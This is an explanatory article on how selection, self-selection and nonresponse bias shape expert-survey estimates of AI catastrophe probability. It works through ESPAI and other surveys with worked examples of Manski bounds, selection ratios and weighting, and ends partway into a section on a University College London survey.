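# Who counts as an expert: selection, self-selection and nonresponse bias in estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

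## The estimates, the people behind them and the range they form

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe are opinions, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Researchers ask people who might know and usually report the median, or middle, answer. Over the past decade they have put versions of the question to published machine-learning researchers, people who work on AI safety, forecasters with good records, and invited panels of specialists.

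Median estimates from three groups range from 0.38% to 25%, a factor of about 65. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in October 2023 the median among researchers who had published AI papers was a 5% chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. It also summarises a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting contests) gave a median of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100. In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety, the median was 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

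That gap comes partly from who was asked and partly from what they were asked. The question put to paper authors had no time limit and assumed that machines will one day outperform human workers at every task. The question put to safety leaders covered only the period up to 2100 and did not mention AI, so a respondent could also count a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such estimates have no data behind them and make guesses look scientific. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI authors, partly agrees. In *FAQ*, her defence of the survey's methods, she calls the forecasts rough estimates, but adds that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be deciding. Either way, an estimate that isn't based on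 observed frequencies is only as credible as the people who gave it, so it matters how they came to give it.

### From target population to reply

Suppose a town library wants to know whether residents would like it to open on Sundays. The target population, the people whose opinions the survey should represent, is every adult in town. The sampling frame is the list from which the librarian draws names. If that list is the register of card holders, nobody without a card can be invited. If the librarian invites 1,000 card holders and 150 answer, the response rate (the share of those invited who answer) is 15%.

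The 850 card holders who did not take the survey are a case of unit nonresponse. Someone who returns the form but leaves the age question blank is a case of item nonresponse. Self-selection means that people place themselves in a group or sample for reasons connected with the opinion in question. For example, forms left on the front desk under a sign about Sunday opening will mostly attract people who want the library open on Sundays.

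Self-selection can also happen long before anyone writes a questionnaire, and a high response rate does not correct it. The librarian could get a reply from every member of the Friends of the Library and still learn little about the town, because people join the Friends out of fondness for the library.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues, followed the same steps on a larger scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that the team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six conferences and journals. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, which is 15% of the working addresses and about 13% of all the names. Engineers who train large models at companies but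 published nothing at those six venues in 2022 were not on the list.

Far fewer than 2,778 people answered most of the individual questions, mostly because the team showed each question to a random fraction of respondents rather than because of item nonresponse. Grace reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### Four claims to expertise

The groups in these surveys offer quite different reasons for listening to them.

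Published machine-learning researchers work directly with the technology, which, Grace and colleagues argue, puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about it, though they may lack skill at forecasting. Safety researchers, who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, have spent the most time on the question of catastrophe, but few people take such a job without already thinking the risk is serious. Superforecasters have a track record, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a recurring forecasting survey, cites evidence that their accuracy persisted over several years of geopolitical questions. Generalists and invited specialists, such as policy advisers, risk managers and scholars of global catastrophe, bring broader knowledge. This matters because AI could do harm through a power grid, a weapons programme or a parliament, and a machine-learning researcher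 may know little about any of them.

For that last group, the people running a panel have to define "expert" themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined experts as people with knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning harms from AI. To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

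These claims conflict, and more data on past contests will not easily settle the matter. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that a general forecaster lacks. They acknowledge that their panel's probabilities may be less well calibrated as a result, meaning less in line with how often such things really happen. The superforecasters' record comes mostly from short-range questions, so it is weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100 than about their forecasts for next spring's elections.

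### Turning disagreement into a range

Someone who cannot decide which group to trust might average the answers. Another course is to keep them all. A credal set is a set of probabilities all treated as admissible when the evidence does not single out one. Its bounds are the lower probability and the upper probability, the smallest and the largest values that the set gives to an event. The simplest way to build one from a survey is the envelope, which runs from the lowest to the highest estimate among the people or groups included. For an event $A$ and estimates $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

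$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_i p_i, \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_i p_i$$

If five hypothetical people give a catastrophe probabilities of 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 40%, the lower probability is 0.5% and the upper is 40%. Removing only the person at 5% changes neither. Removing only the person at 40% reduces the upper probability to 12%, and removing only the person at 0.5% raises the lower probability fourfold, to 2%.

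Suppose a government would pay for an expensive safeguard whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 20%. With all five people included, the range of probabilities extends from below 20% to above it, so it doesn't settle whether to pay. If the person at 40% had not been invited, every probability in the range would be below 20%, and the government would reject the safeguard.

The median depends much less on any one person. Dropping the person at 40% lowers it from 5% to 3.5%, and in a survey of a thousand people, losing one would hardly change it. The envelope would still depend on just two of the thousand, those with the lowest and highest estimates. Adding respondents makes the median more precise but can only widen the envelope or leave it unchanged. So a choice about whom to include can move a bound a long way while barely changing the median.

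### What counts as a catastrophe

An envelope makes sense only if everyone in it gave a probability for the same event, and the surveys ask about several.

Extinction is the narrowest of the events these estimates cover. The superforecasters' 0.38% in the 2022 tournament refers to extinction alone, though the tournament had a separate question about a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. The 2023 ESPAI used a wider event in its more specific questions, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the safety leaders' poll used a similar phrase. Disempowerment adds futures in which people survive but have lost control of what happens to them, and respondents disagree about where it begins. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count any future in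 which considered human preferences still have a major influence, even if no humans of today's kind remain.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted this survey in May and June 2026. The survey also included a question about a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues set their catastrophic level at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss, and they also included harms without a price, such as the global collapse of democracy.

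| Survey | Event | Horizon | Cause | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022, extinction question | Extinction | By 2100 | AI | None |
| ESPAI 2023, general question | "Extremely bad" outcome, e.g. extinction | None | Machines better than people at every task | Such machines will exist |
| ESPAI 2023, specific questions | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None, or 100 years | AI advances, or failure to control AI | None |
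| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Any | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, catastrophe | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | AI, or any | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | AI | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Five years | Each of 24 AI risks | With or without added mitigation |

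Several of these events are nested. Any disaster that quickly kills everyone also kills at least a tenth of humanity, and any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity kills at least a million people. A consistent person must therefore give the less deadly threshold at least as high a probability as the deadlier one, for the same cause and time horizon. Disempowerment doesn't fit this ordering because it need not kill anybody.

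The word "or" in a threshold also puts very different events in the same class. A cyberattack on banks could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and it would then be classed with an event that killed a million people. When Saeri and colleagues tested their scale, they had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that in a year. Their panel later gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, whereas forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because a catastrophe in the tournament forecasts meant about 800 million deaths.

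### Horizon, cause and condition

Even for the same event, estimates can vary greatly with the deadline. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.08% probability by 2030 and a 2% probability by 2100, 25 times as high.

Deadlines also change in retelling. Shendruk quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, an AI company, who in September 2026 put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". A few lines later, the article gives the deadline for the same 10% as 2030. If the risk were the same every year (a crude assumption), 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030.

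Whether a question specifies AI as the cause matters less in the available figures. In a world of rapid AI progress, the LEAP experts' median estimates were 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for one from any source, and the median share of the total risk they attributed to AI was about two-thirds. Applying that share to the safety leaders' 25% gives roughly 17% for AI. The safety leaders would probably attribute a larger share to AI, given what they work on, so the omission of "AI" from their question seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 25% and 5%.

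Question wording can lead survey respondents to give logically inconsistent estimates. ESPAI gave each respondent one of three questions at random. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% among those asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10% among those asked about human inability to control AI systems causing it. The second figure should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end badly. Because the questions were assigned at random, differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the result. A twofold difference between two separate surveys is therefore weak evidence that their respondents think differently.

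Conditions are the assumptions a respondent must make before answering. LEAP experts gave a median probability of 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who held both views, treated slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and gave rapid progress a 25% chance would have an unconditional estimate of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. A survey could accurately record this person's estimate as 2%, 4% or 10%, depending on the question.

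The survey's date also matters, because opinion may have changed since 2023. About 35% of ESPAI respondents that year said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the higher figure at most suggests a shift in opinion.

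Comparisons between groups are cleanest when every group answers the same question at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups about its event of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%. The two exercises were nearly four years apart and did not have the same experts, but superforecasters evidently do not give low probabilities to every bad outcome from AI. How far they differ from the other groups depends on how extreme the outcome is.

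## How missing answers can distort a survey result

Suppose 15% of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and on average they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 16%. Suppose the other 85% would have answered 8% on average. The mean for everyone invited would then be 0.15 × 16% + 0.85 × 8% = 9.2%, so the published figure of 16% is 6.8 percentage points too high. This error is called nonresponse bias, and it arises here because the researchers who replied hold different views from those who didn't.

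### Two formulas for the bias

Let $r$ be the response rate, $\bar{y}_R$ the mean among respondents, $\bar{y}_N$ the mean that nonrespondents would have given, and $\bar{y}$ the mean for everybody. Then

$$\text{bias} = \bar{y}_R - \bar{y} = (1 - r)(\bar{y}_R - \bar{y}_N)$$

In the example, the bias is 0.85 × (16 − 8) = 6.8 points. A low response rate does not bias the mean by itself. If the 85% who did not reply would also have averaged 16%, the difference would be zero, and so would the bias. A large difference in opinion also matters little when nearly everyone replies. At a 90% response rate, the same 8-point difference would move the mean by only 0.8 points. A survey team can calculate the nonresponse rate exactly, but it usually has no data on how nonrespondents' answers would have differed.

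This formula sorts people into those who reply and those who don't, as though each person's choice were fixed in advance. In practice the same researcher might answer an email in a quiet week and ignore it before a deadline. Survey statisticians therefore often give each person a response propensity, the probability that they reply if invited. With $\phi$ for propensity and $y$ for a person's estimate, Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, gives the bias as approximately

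$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\phi, y)}{\bar{\phi}} = \frac{\rho_{\phi,y}\,\sigma_\phi\,\sigma_y}{\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average propensity, the covariance measures how much propensity and opinion rise together, $\rho_{\phi,y}$ is their correlation, and the two $\sigma$ terms are their standard deviations. Each person's estimate counts towards the respondents' mean in proportion to that person's propensity, so the expected mean is about the average of $\phi y$ divided by the average of $\phi$. Subtracting the true average of $y$ leaves the covariance divided by the average propensity.

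Suppose half of a population puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% and has a 10% chance of replying to a survey, while the other half puts it at 20% and has a 20% chance of replying. The expected response rate is 15%, and the population's mean estimate is 12%. The respondents' mean is (0.1 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%) / (0.1 + 0.2) = 14.7%, which is 2.7 points too high. If reminders double everyone's chance of replying, to 20% and 40%, the response rate doubles to 30% but the bias does not change, because the more worried half are still twice as likely to reply. If the reminders instead add ten percentage points to everyone's chance of replying, giving 20% and 30%, the bias falls to 1.6 points. Extra replies reduce this bias only if they bring the ratio of the two halves' response rates closer to 1.

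The correlation $\rho_{\phi,y}$ and the spread of opinion $\sigma_y$ also vary from question to question, so Tourangeau treats nonresponse bias as a property of an estimate rather than of a whole survey. The same respondents could give a nearly unbiased estimate of when AI will write a hit song and a badly biased estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Bounds without assumptions

Researchers who don't know what the nonrespondents think can still calculate the most extreme results that the missing answers would allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s onward. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, point out that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey had used the same kind of bounds in a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, but that later researchers had not followed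 it up.

Let $H$ mean that a person gives catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The share of the whole population in $H$ is

$$P(H) = r\,P(H \mid \text{reply}) + (1 - r)\,P(H \mid \text{no reply})$$

The survey provides every term except the last probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose 15% reply and 40% of them are in $H$. The population share is then 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% if no nonrespondents are in $H$, and 6% + 85% = 91% if all of them are. This range is 85 percentage points wide, which equals the nonresponse rate, so surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

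The same calculation gives a useful answer when most people respond. Horowitz and Manski applied it to an American survey that had tried to follow 6,812 young people since 1979. By 1991 the survey had employment data for 5,556 of them, and 78.0% of those had a job. With 18.4% of the answers missing, the employment rate in the population had to lie between 63.6% and 82.1%. Sampling error widened that range by only about one percentage point at each end, so missing answers created much more uncertainty than sampling did.

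In the summer of 2024, callers for a *New York Times*/Siena College poll tried more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) calculated that, without any assumption about the people who did not respond, the result should be 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

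The worst case is very implausible, because it requires all the researchers who didn't reply, 85% of those contacted, to share the same view. Horowitz and Manski concede that their analysis is very conservative, but defend it as a starting point that people can accept even when they disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. The bounds show what the replies alone establish. Any more precise estimate depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply, and with a 15% response rate it depends on them heavily.

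Fairly weak assumptions can narrow the range. If between 10% and 40% of nonrespondents are in $H$, the population share lies between 14.5% and 40%. An assumption about which group is more willing to answer also removes much of the range. In *Nonparametric Bounds on the Income Distribution in the Presence of Item Nonresponse*, Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest (1999) assumed that high earners in a Dutch household survey were less willing to declare their income. The equivalent here would be that worried researchers are at least as willing to reply as unworried ones. The population share then can't exceed the respondents' 40%, and the range shrinks from 6–91% to 6–40%.

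### Why the median needs more than half to reply

When fewer than half of the people surveyed respond, the worst-case calculation gives no information about the median. If 15 of 100 researchers reply, the 85 who don't are a majority. The median for all 100 would be 0% if those 85 would all have answered 0%, and 100% if they would all have answered 100%, whatever the other 15 said.

Once more than half reply, the nonrespondents can no longer outvote them. Vazquez-Alvarez and colleagues give the general rule, which for the median places it between these two points in the respondents' own ranking:

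$$1 - \frac{0.5}{r} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.5}{r}$$

At a 60% response rate, the population median lies between the respondents' 17th and 83rd percentiles. In the Dutch survey, where 8% of 2,207 adults withheld their income, the population's median income lay between the respondents' 46th and 54th percentiles. At a 15% response rate, the formula gives percentiles below 0 and above 100, so the responses place no bound on the population median. A median of 5% from such a survey describes the people who answered, and applying it to everyone on the list requires an assumption about the people who did not answer.

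Losing one respondent barely moves a median, but the median can shift a lot when most of the people who could have answered are missing.

### From the worst case to a selection ratio

A more realistic approach is to ask how strongly concern about AI affects the decision to reply. The selection ratio is how many times likelier concerned people are to end up in the sample than unconcerned people. If $s$ is the share of respondents who count as concerned and $k$ is the selection ratio, the share in the population is

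$$p = \frac{s}{s + k(1 - s)}$$

If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the odds of holding that view among respondents are 2 to 3. An online dispute over the ESPAI used a selection ratio of three, which would mean that people with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Correcting for this lowers the odds among everyone invited to 2 to 9, a share of 2/11, or about 18%.

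Of every 1,000 people invited, 150 reply, 60 of them concerned and 90 unconcerned. If concerned people were three times as likely to reply, the 1,000 must have included about 182 concerned people, a third of whom replied, and 818 unconcerned people, of whom 11% replied. If unconcerned people were three times as likely to reply, 67% of the 1,000 must have been concerned.

The response rate does not appear in the formula, so a survey that half the population answered would need the same correction as one that 15% answered, if the ratio were the same in both. But the response rate limits how large the ratio can be, because nobody can reply with a probability above one. At a 15% response rate, the worst-case figure of 6% occurs when every concerned person replies and just under a tenth of the unconcerned do, a ratio of a little over ten. The same formula applies to any earlier stage that some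 people are more likely to pass than others, including entry into a profession, and the ratios from successive stages multiply.

Nonresponse also shifts the median. To correct for a threefold difference in response rates, the analyst counts each respondent whose estimate is below 10% three times and every other respondent once. The 60% of respondents below 10% then have a weight of 1.8 and the other 40% have a weight of 0.4, for a total of 2.2. Counting up from the lowest estimate, the analyst reaches half that total, 1.1, after 1.1 / 3, or 37%, of the respondents, so the population median is at about the respondents' 37th percentile.

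| Selection ratio | Population share giving at least 10% | Population median, as a percentile of respondents | Lowest that percentile could be if the jump were elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50th | 50th |
| 1.5 | 31% | 43rd | 40th |
| 2 | 25% | 40th | 33rd |
| 3 | 18% | 37th | 25th |
| 5 | 12% | 34th | 17th |

Even a ratio of 1.5 lowers the share by nine points. The margin of sampling error on a 40% share among 1,000 respondents is about three points, so modest selection could easily distort a result by more than the error that surveys usually report.

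### Where the jump in propensity falls

The table's last column allows for willingness to reply changing at an estimate other than 10%. Perhaps people delete the invitation because they think the whole subject is nonsense, in which case the change comes at an estimate close to zero. Or only people who expect disaster may make a special effort to answer, which would put the change at a high estimate.

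A made-up example shows how much missing answers can distort a result. In it, 20% of respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 0%, 40% put it at 5%, 30% at 20%, and 10% at 80%. The mean answer is 16%, the median is 5%, and 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher. The selection ratio is three in every row below except the first.

| People likelier to reply | Population share giving at least 10% | Population mean | Population median, as a percentile of respondents |
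|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 16% | 50th |
| Those who answer 5% or more | 29% | 11.4% | 30th |
| Those who answer 20% or more | 18% | 9.1% | 37th |
| Those who answer 80% | 36% | 11.4% | 47th |

The correction changes the share at or above 10% most when the jump in response rates falls exactly at 10%, because it then reduces the weight of every answer in that share and no others. If only the people at 80% are unusually keen to reply, the share hardly changes, but the mean still drops by nearly a third. The median stays at 5% in every row because the respondents from the 20th to the 60th percentile all gave that answer. But with the jump just above zero, any ratio larger than four would move the median straight to 0%. When many people choose the same round number, the median can look stable until the correction is large enough to move it past that group.

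Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, use a method from Aronow and Lee that limits how much more likely some people can be to respond than others. They explain that, under such a limit, the most extreme mean always comes from a single sharp jump in the likelihood of responding. They find such jumps implausible in many applications and look for ways to exclude them. In their example, 847 Aymara students in Chile took a university admission test and scored 502 on average. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take it, the average for all Aymara students could be anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming that scores are distributed symmetrically narrows this range to between 426 and 578.

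That refinement would help little with probabilities of catastrophe. These estimates may not be spread evenly around a centre, and Miratrix and colleagues acknowledge that plausible assumptions about shape are harder to find when estimating the share of people who answer yes to a yes-or-no question. For these surveys, it seems better to try several positions for the jump and report how much the result changes.

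### Does a low response rate predict a large bias?

The formulas do not show how strongly replying is usually linked to opinion. The standard evidence comes from a 2008 meta-analysis by Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva, which pooled 959 estimates of nonresponse bias from 59 earlier studies. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), they found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias.

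In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalyzed the same data and reached a less dismissive conclusion about response rates. Tourangeau reports that across 955 individual estimates, the correlation between response rate and the size of the bias (as a percentage of the full-sample value) was −0.19, so response rates explained less than 4% of the variation. When the two researchers averaged the bias within each survey, the correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.55, depending on the measure and on how they weighted the surveys. Differences between surveys accounted for 21% to 40% of the variation in bias.

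Both findings can be true. Surveys with higher response rates tend to have less bias on average across their questions, but most of the variation in bias is among questions in the same survey, and the response rate doesn't show which questions are biased. Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, treats the reanalysis as a correction to colleagues who had concluded that response rates don't matter, and quotes its conclusion that they are "far from irrelevant". He also wants surveys to use other indicators, such as how evenly different kinds of people responded.

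The amount of distortion varies a lot between surveys. The National Research Council describes two American opinion surveys, one with a 25% response rate and one with 50%. Their results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. By contrast, a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that from a census with a 96.5% response rate.

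A threefold selection ratio at the 10% threshold would mean an error of 22 points, far more than the largest difference between those two American surveys. This is only weak evidence that a ratio of three is too high, because even the better survey missed half of its sample. The meta-analysis is also hard to apply here, because it compares respondents with the full sample and so covers only matters on which its studies had data for everyone. No one has such data on what researchers who did not respond think about extinction.

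### When the topic decides who replies

Leverage-salience theory is the main theory of when nonresponse distorts a survey result. According to this theory, features of a request, such as its topic, sponsor or payment, matter more to some people than to others, and each feature has more effect the more prominently the invitation presents it. Nonresponse can distort the result when people accept or refuse because of the topic.

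In *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), Groves, Presser and Dipko tested three predictions of the theory: that people cooperate more readily on topics that interest them, that payment weakens this tendency, and that the tendency can bias the results. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) cites the study among the research linking interest in a topic to participation.

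The theory implies that people's opinions about AI would affect who responds to a survey more strongly if the invitation were headed "Will AI kill everyone?" than if it were about progress in the field. It also implies that a decent payment should bring in some people who don't care about either topic. People who accept a blandly worded invitation may then answer the question about extinction simply because it is the next one on the screen.

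However, researchers who find talk of extinction absurd may be as interested in the survey, and as eager to reply, as those who worry about it. Suppose a quarter of the population give a negligible risk, half give a middling one and a quarter give a high one, and people at both ends are twice as likely to reply as those in the middle. Each group then makes up a third of the sample. The median barely changes, but the share of people at the ends rises from half of the population to two-thirds of the respondents, so the survey exaggerates how much researchers disagree. That would matter for anyone who uses the spread of answers to set a range of admissible probabilities, and a test that looks only for a shift in the average would miss it.

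### What weighting can and cannot repair

Survey teams often try to correct for nonresponse by weighting. If women are half of the population but 60% of the respondents, the team counts each woman's answer a little less and each man's a little more, so that the proportions match. This works when the respondents in each group think like the nonrespondents in that group. The National Research Council describes an American survey on adult education in which women were more likely than men to respond, and weighting by sex resolved the problem.

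It also gives an example where weighting fails. People who do volunteer work answer surveys at higher rates than people who don't, so surveys overestimate how common volunteering is, and the overestimate probably grew as response rates fell. The same difference appears within demographic groups. Giving more weight to replies from young men or retired women doesn't help if those who replied volunteer more than those who didn't.

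Opinions about AI could work the same way. Imagine that academics and company researchers each make up half of a population, and that 18% of the academics and 12% of the company researchers reply to a survey. Among those who reply, 48% of the academics and 28% of the company researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The unweighted share is 40%, and weighting the two groups equally lowers it to 38%. But suppose that in both groups, people who hold this view were three times as likely to reply as people who don't. The true shares are then about 24% of academics and 11% of company researchers, or 17.5% of the population. The unweighted result is 22.5 points too high, and weighting corrects only two of those points.

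Weights can even move an estimate the wrong way. In the American employment data, Horowitz and Manski found that the weights supplied with the survey raised the estimated employment rate from 78.0% to 79.6%. For that to be right, 86.7% of the missing people would have needed jobs, yet other research on the same survey had found that people who dropped out were less likely to have been working than those who stayed. (The survey's designers had meant the weights for a larger sample, but researchers often applied them to this one.)

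Background information is more useful when an analyst can also defend some limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents. Dominitz and Manski show that knowing respondents' age or education does not by itself narrow the worst-case range, but can narrow it if the analyst sets separate limits for each group. In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (2019), Tudball, Zhao and colleagues likewise used response rates and population averages to rule out some patterns of selection. They obtained informative ranges for the effect of education on income in UK Biobank, a health study whose participants are highly selected.

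Horowitz and Manski also explain why a survey can be biased even when weighting hardly changes its results, a finding that researchers often report as reassurance. If the characteristics used for weighting are unrelated to opinion among the respondents, the weighted and unweighted means will be the same, however unusual the respondents are. A survey of AI researchers could match the population by country, seniority and employer and still overstate their concern if the more worried researchers in each group were more likely to reply.

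## Surveys of published AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, the worst being an existential catastrophe. On average, the general-intelligence conference-goers gave that outcome 24%, the most-cited authors 8% and the Greek members 6%.

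Everyone answered the same question, so the fourfold gap must come from whom Müller and Bostrom invited and who replied. The average across all 170 respondents was 18%, but two-thirds of them came from the conferences. A different mix of invitations would have produced a different average, and no mix is obviously right.

### How the ESPAI finds its respondents

The ESPAI team chooses a set of publication venues and emails every author it can reach who published there in the previous year, rather than hand-picking experts. The first round, in 2016, used NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The team invited 1,634 authors and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. The 2022 round used the same two conferences and got 738 replies from about 4,300 invitations, or 17%.

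In 2023 the team added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and invited every author with a working email address. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The fall in the response rate is roughly what one would expect from a longer list of invitees. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but the analysis implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

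The team tries to attract researchers who have no special interest in AI risk by paying participants and limiting the clues about the survey's content that they see before agreeing to take part.

Respondents then get different questions at random. In 2023 each person saw four of 39 tasks and estimated when AI would be able to do them. Some then estimated when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could take over every occupation. Everyone got the general question about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, plus one of three more specific questions about extinction. About half got the first of these three, and a quarter got each of the others. Giving each person only some of the questions, chosen at random, keeps the survey short and lets the team measure the effect of wording.

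### What respondents answered in 2023

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming machines that outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

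The median answer was 5%, but answers varied widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the first specific question and found that the middle 90% of them ran from 0% to 70%. The full range was 0% to 100%, so it rules nothing out. High answers also pull the mean up to about 16%, three times the median, so people who quote 5% and 16% may be describing the same replies.

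The general question had a mean of 9%, against 16.2% for the first specific question, even though it should have had the higher mean, since it covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that very powerful machines will exist. Differences between respondents can't explain this, because the people who answered the specific question were a random half of those who answered the general one. The format is a likelier cause. For the general question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so any probability they gave to a good outcome left less for the others. For each specific question, they gave a single probability.

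Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians. But the choice of format affects the mean about as much as substantial nonresponse bias would.

Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions take an existential-risk perspective and assume that people will build machines able to do everything. The general question does make that assumption, but the three specific questions do not, and their mean answers were higher. The objection about perspective is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is a real possibility, and a respondent who has never considered it may write 5% because that looks like a small number.

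Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds of rare events gave far lower estimates. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers because they are more used to handling small probabilities, but the ESPAI did not test this.

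### How stable the answers are

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed nearly the same population. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 (20%) took part. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was lower, at 2%. Because answers bunch at a few round numbers, a difference of that size between two surveys means little.

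Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This may not mean that researchers grew more optimistic, because the mean for the first specific question was 15.7% in 2022 (from only 149 people) and 16.2% in 2023, according to Grace and colleagues. The added venues don't seem to explain the fall either, since authors from the original two conferences, 58% of the 2023 sample, held very similar opinions to the sample as a whole.

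The 2023 round remains the standard reference, although its answers are now more than three years old. Its peer-reviewed version appeared in October 2025, and in November 2026 Kauk still used it as the human benchmark for a study of AI models. Kauk put the first specific question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers add little to the researchers' own. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls and other human writing.

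### The University College London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides the uncertainty normal in science. They also note that the organisation behind the ESPAI focuses on existential risk. Their own survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

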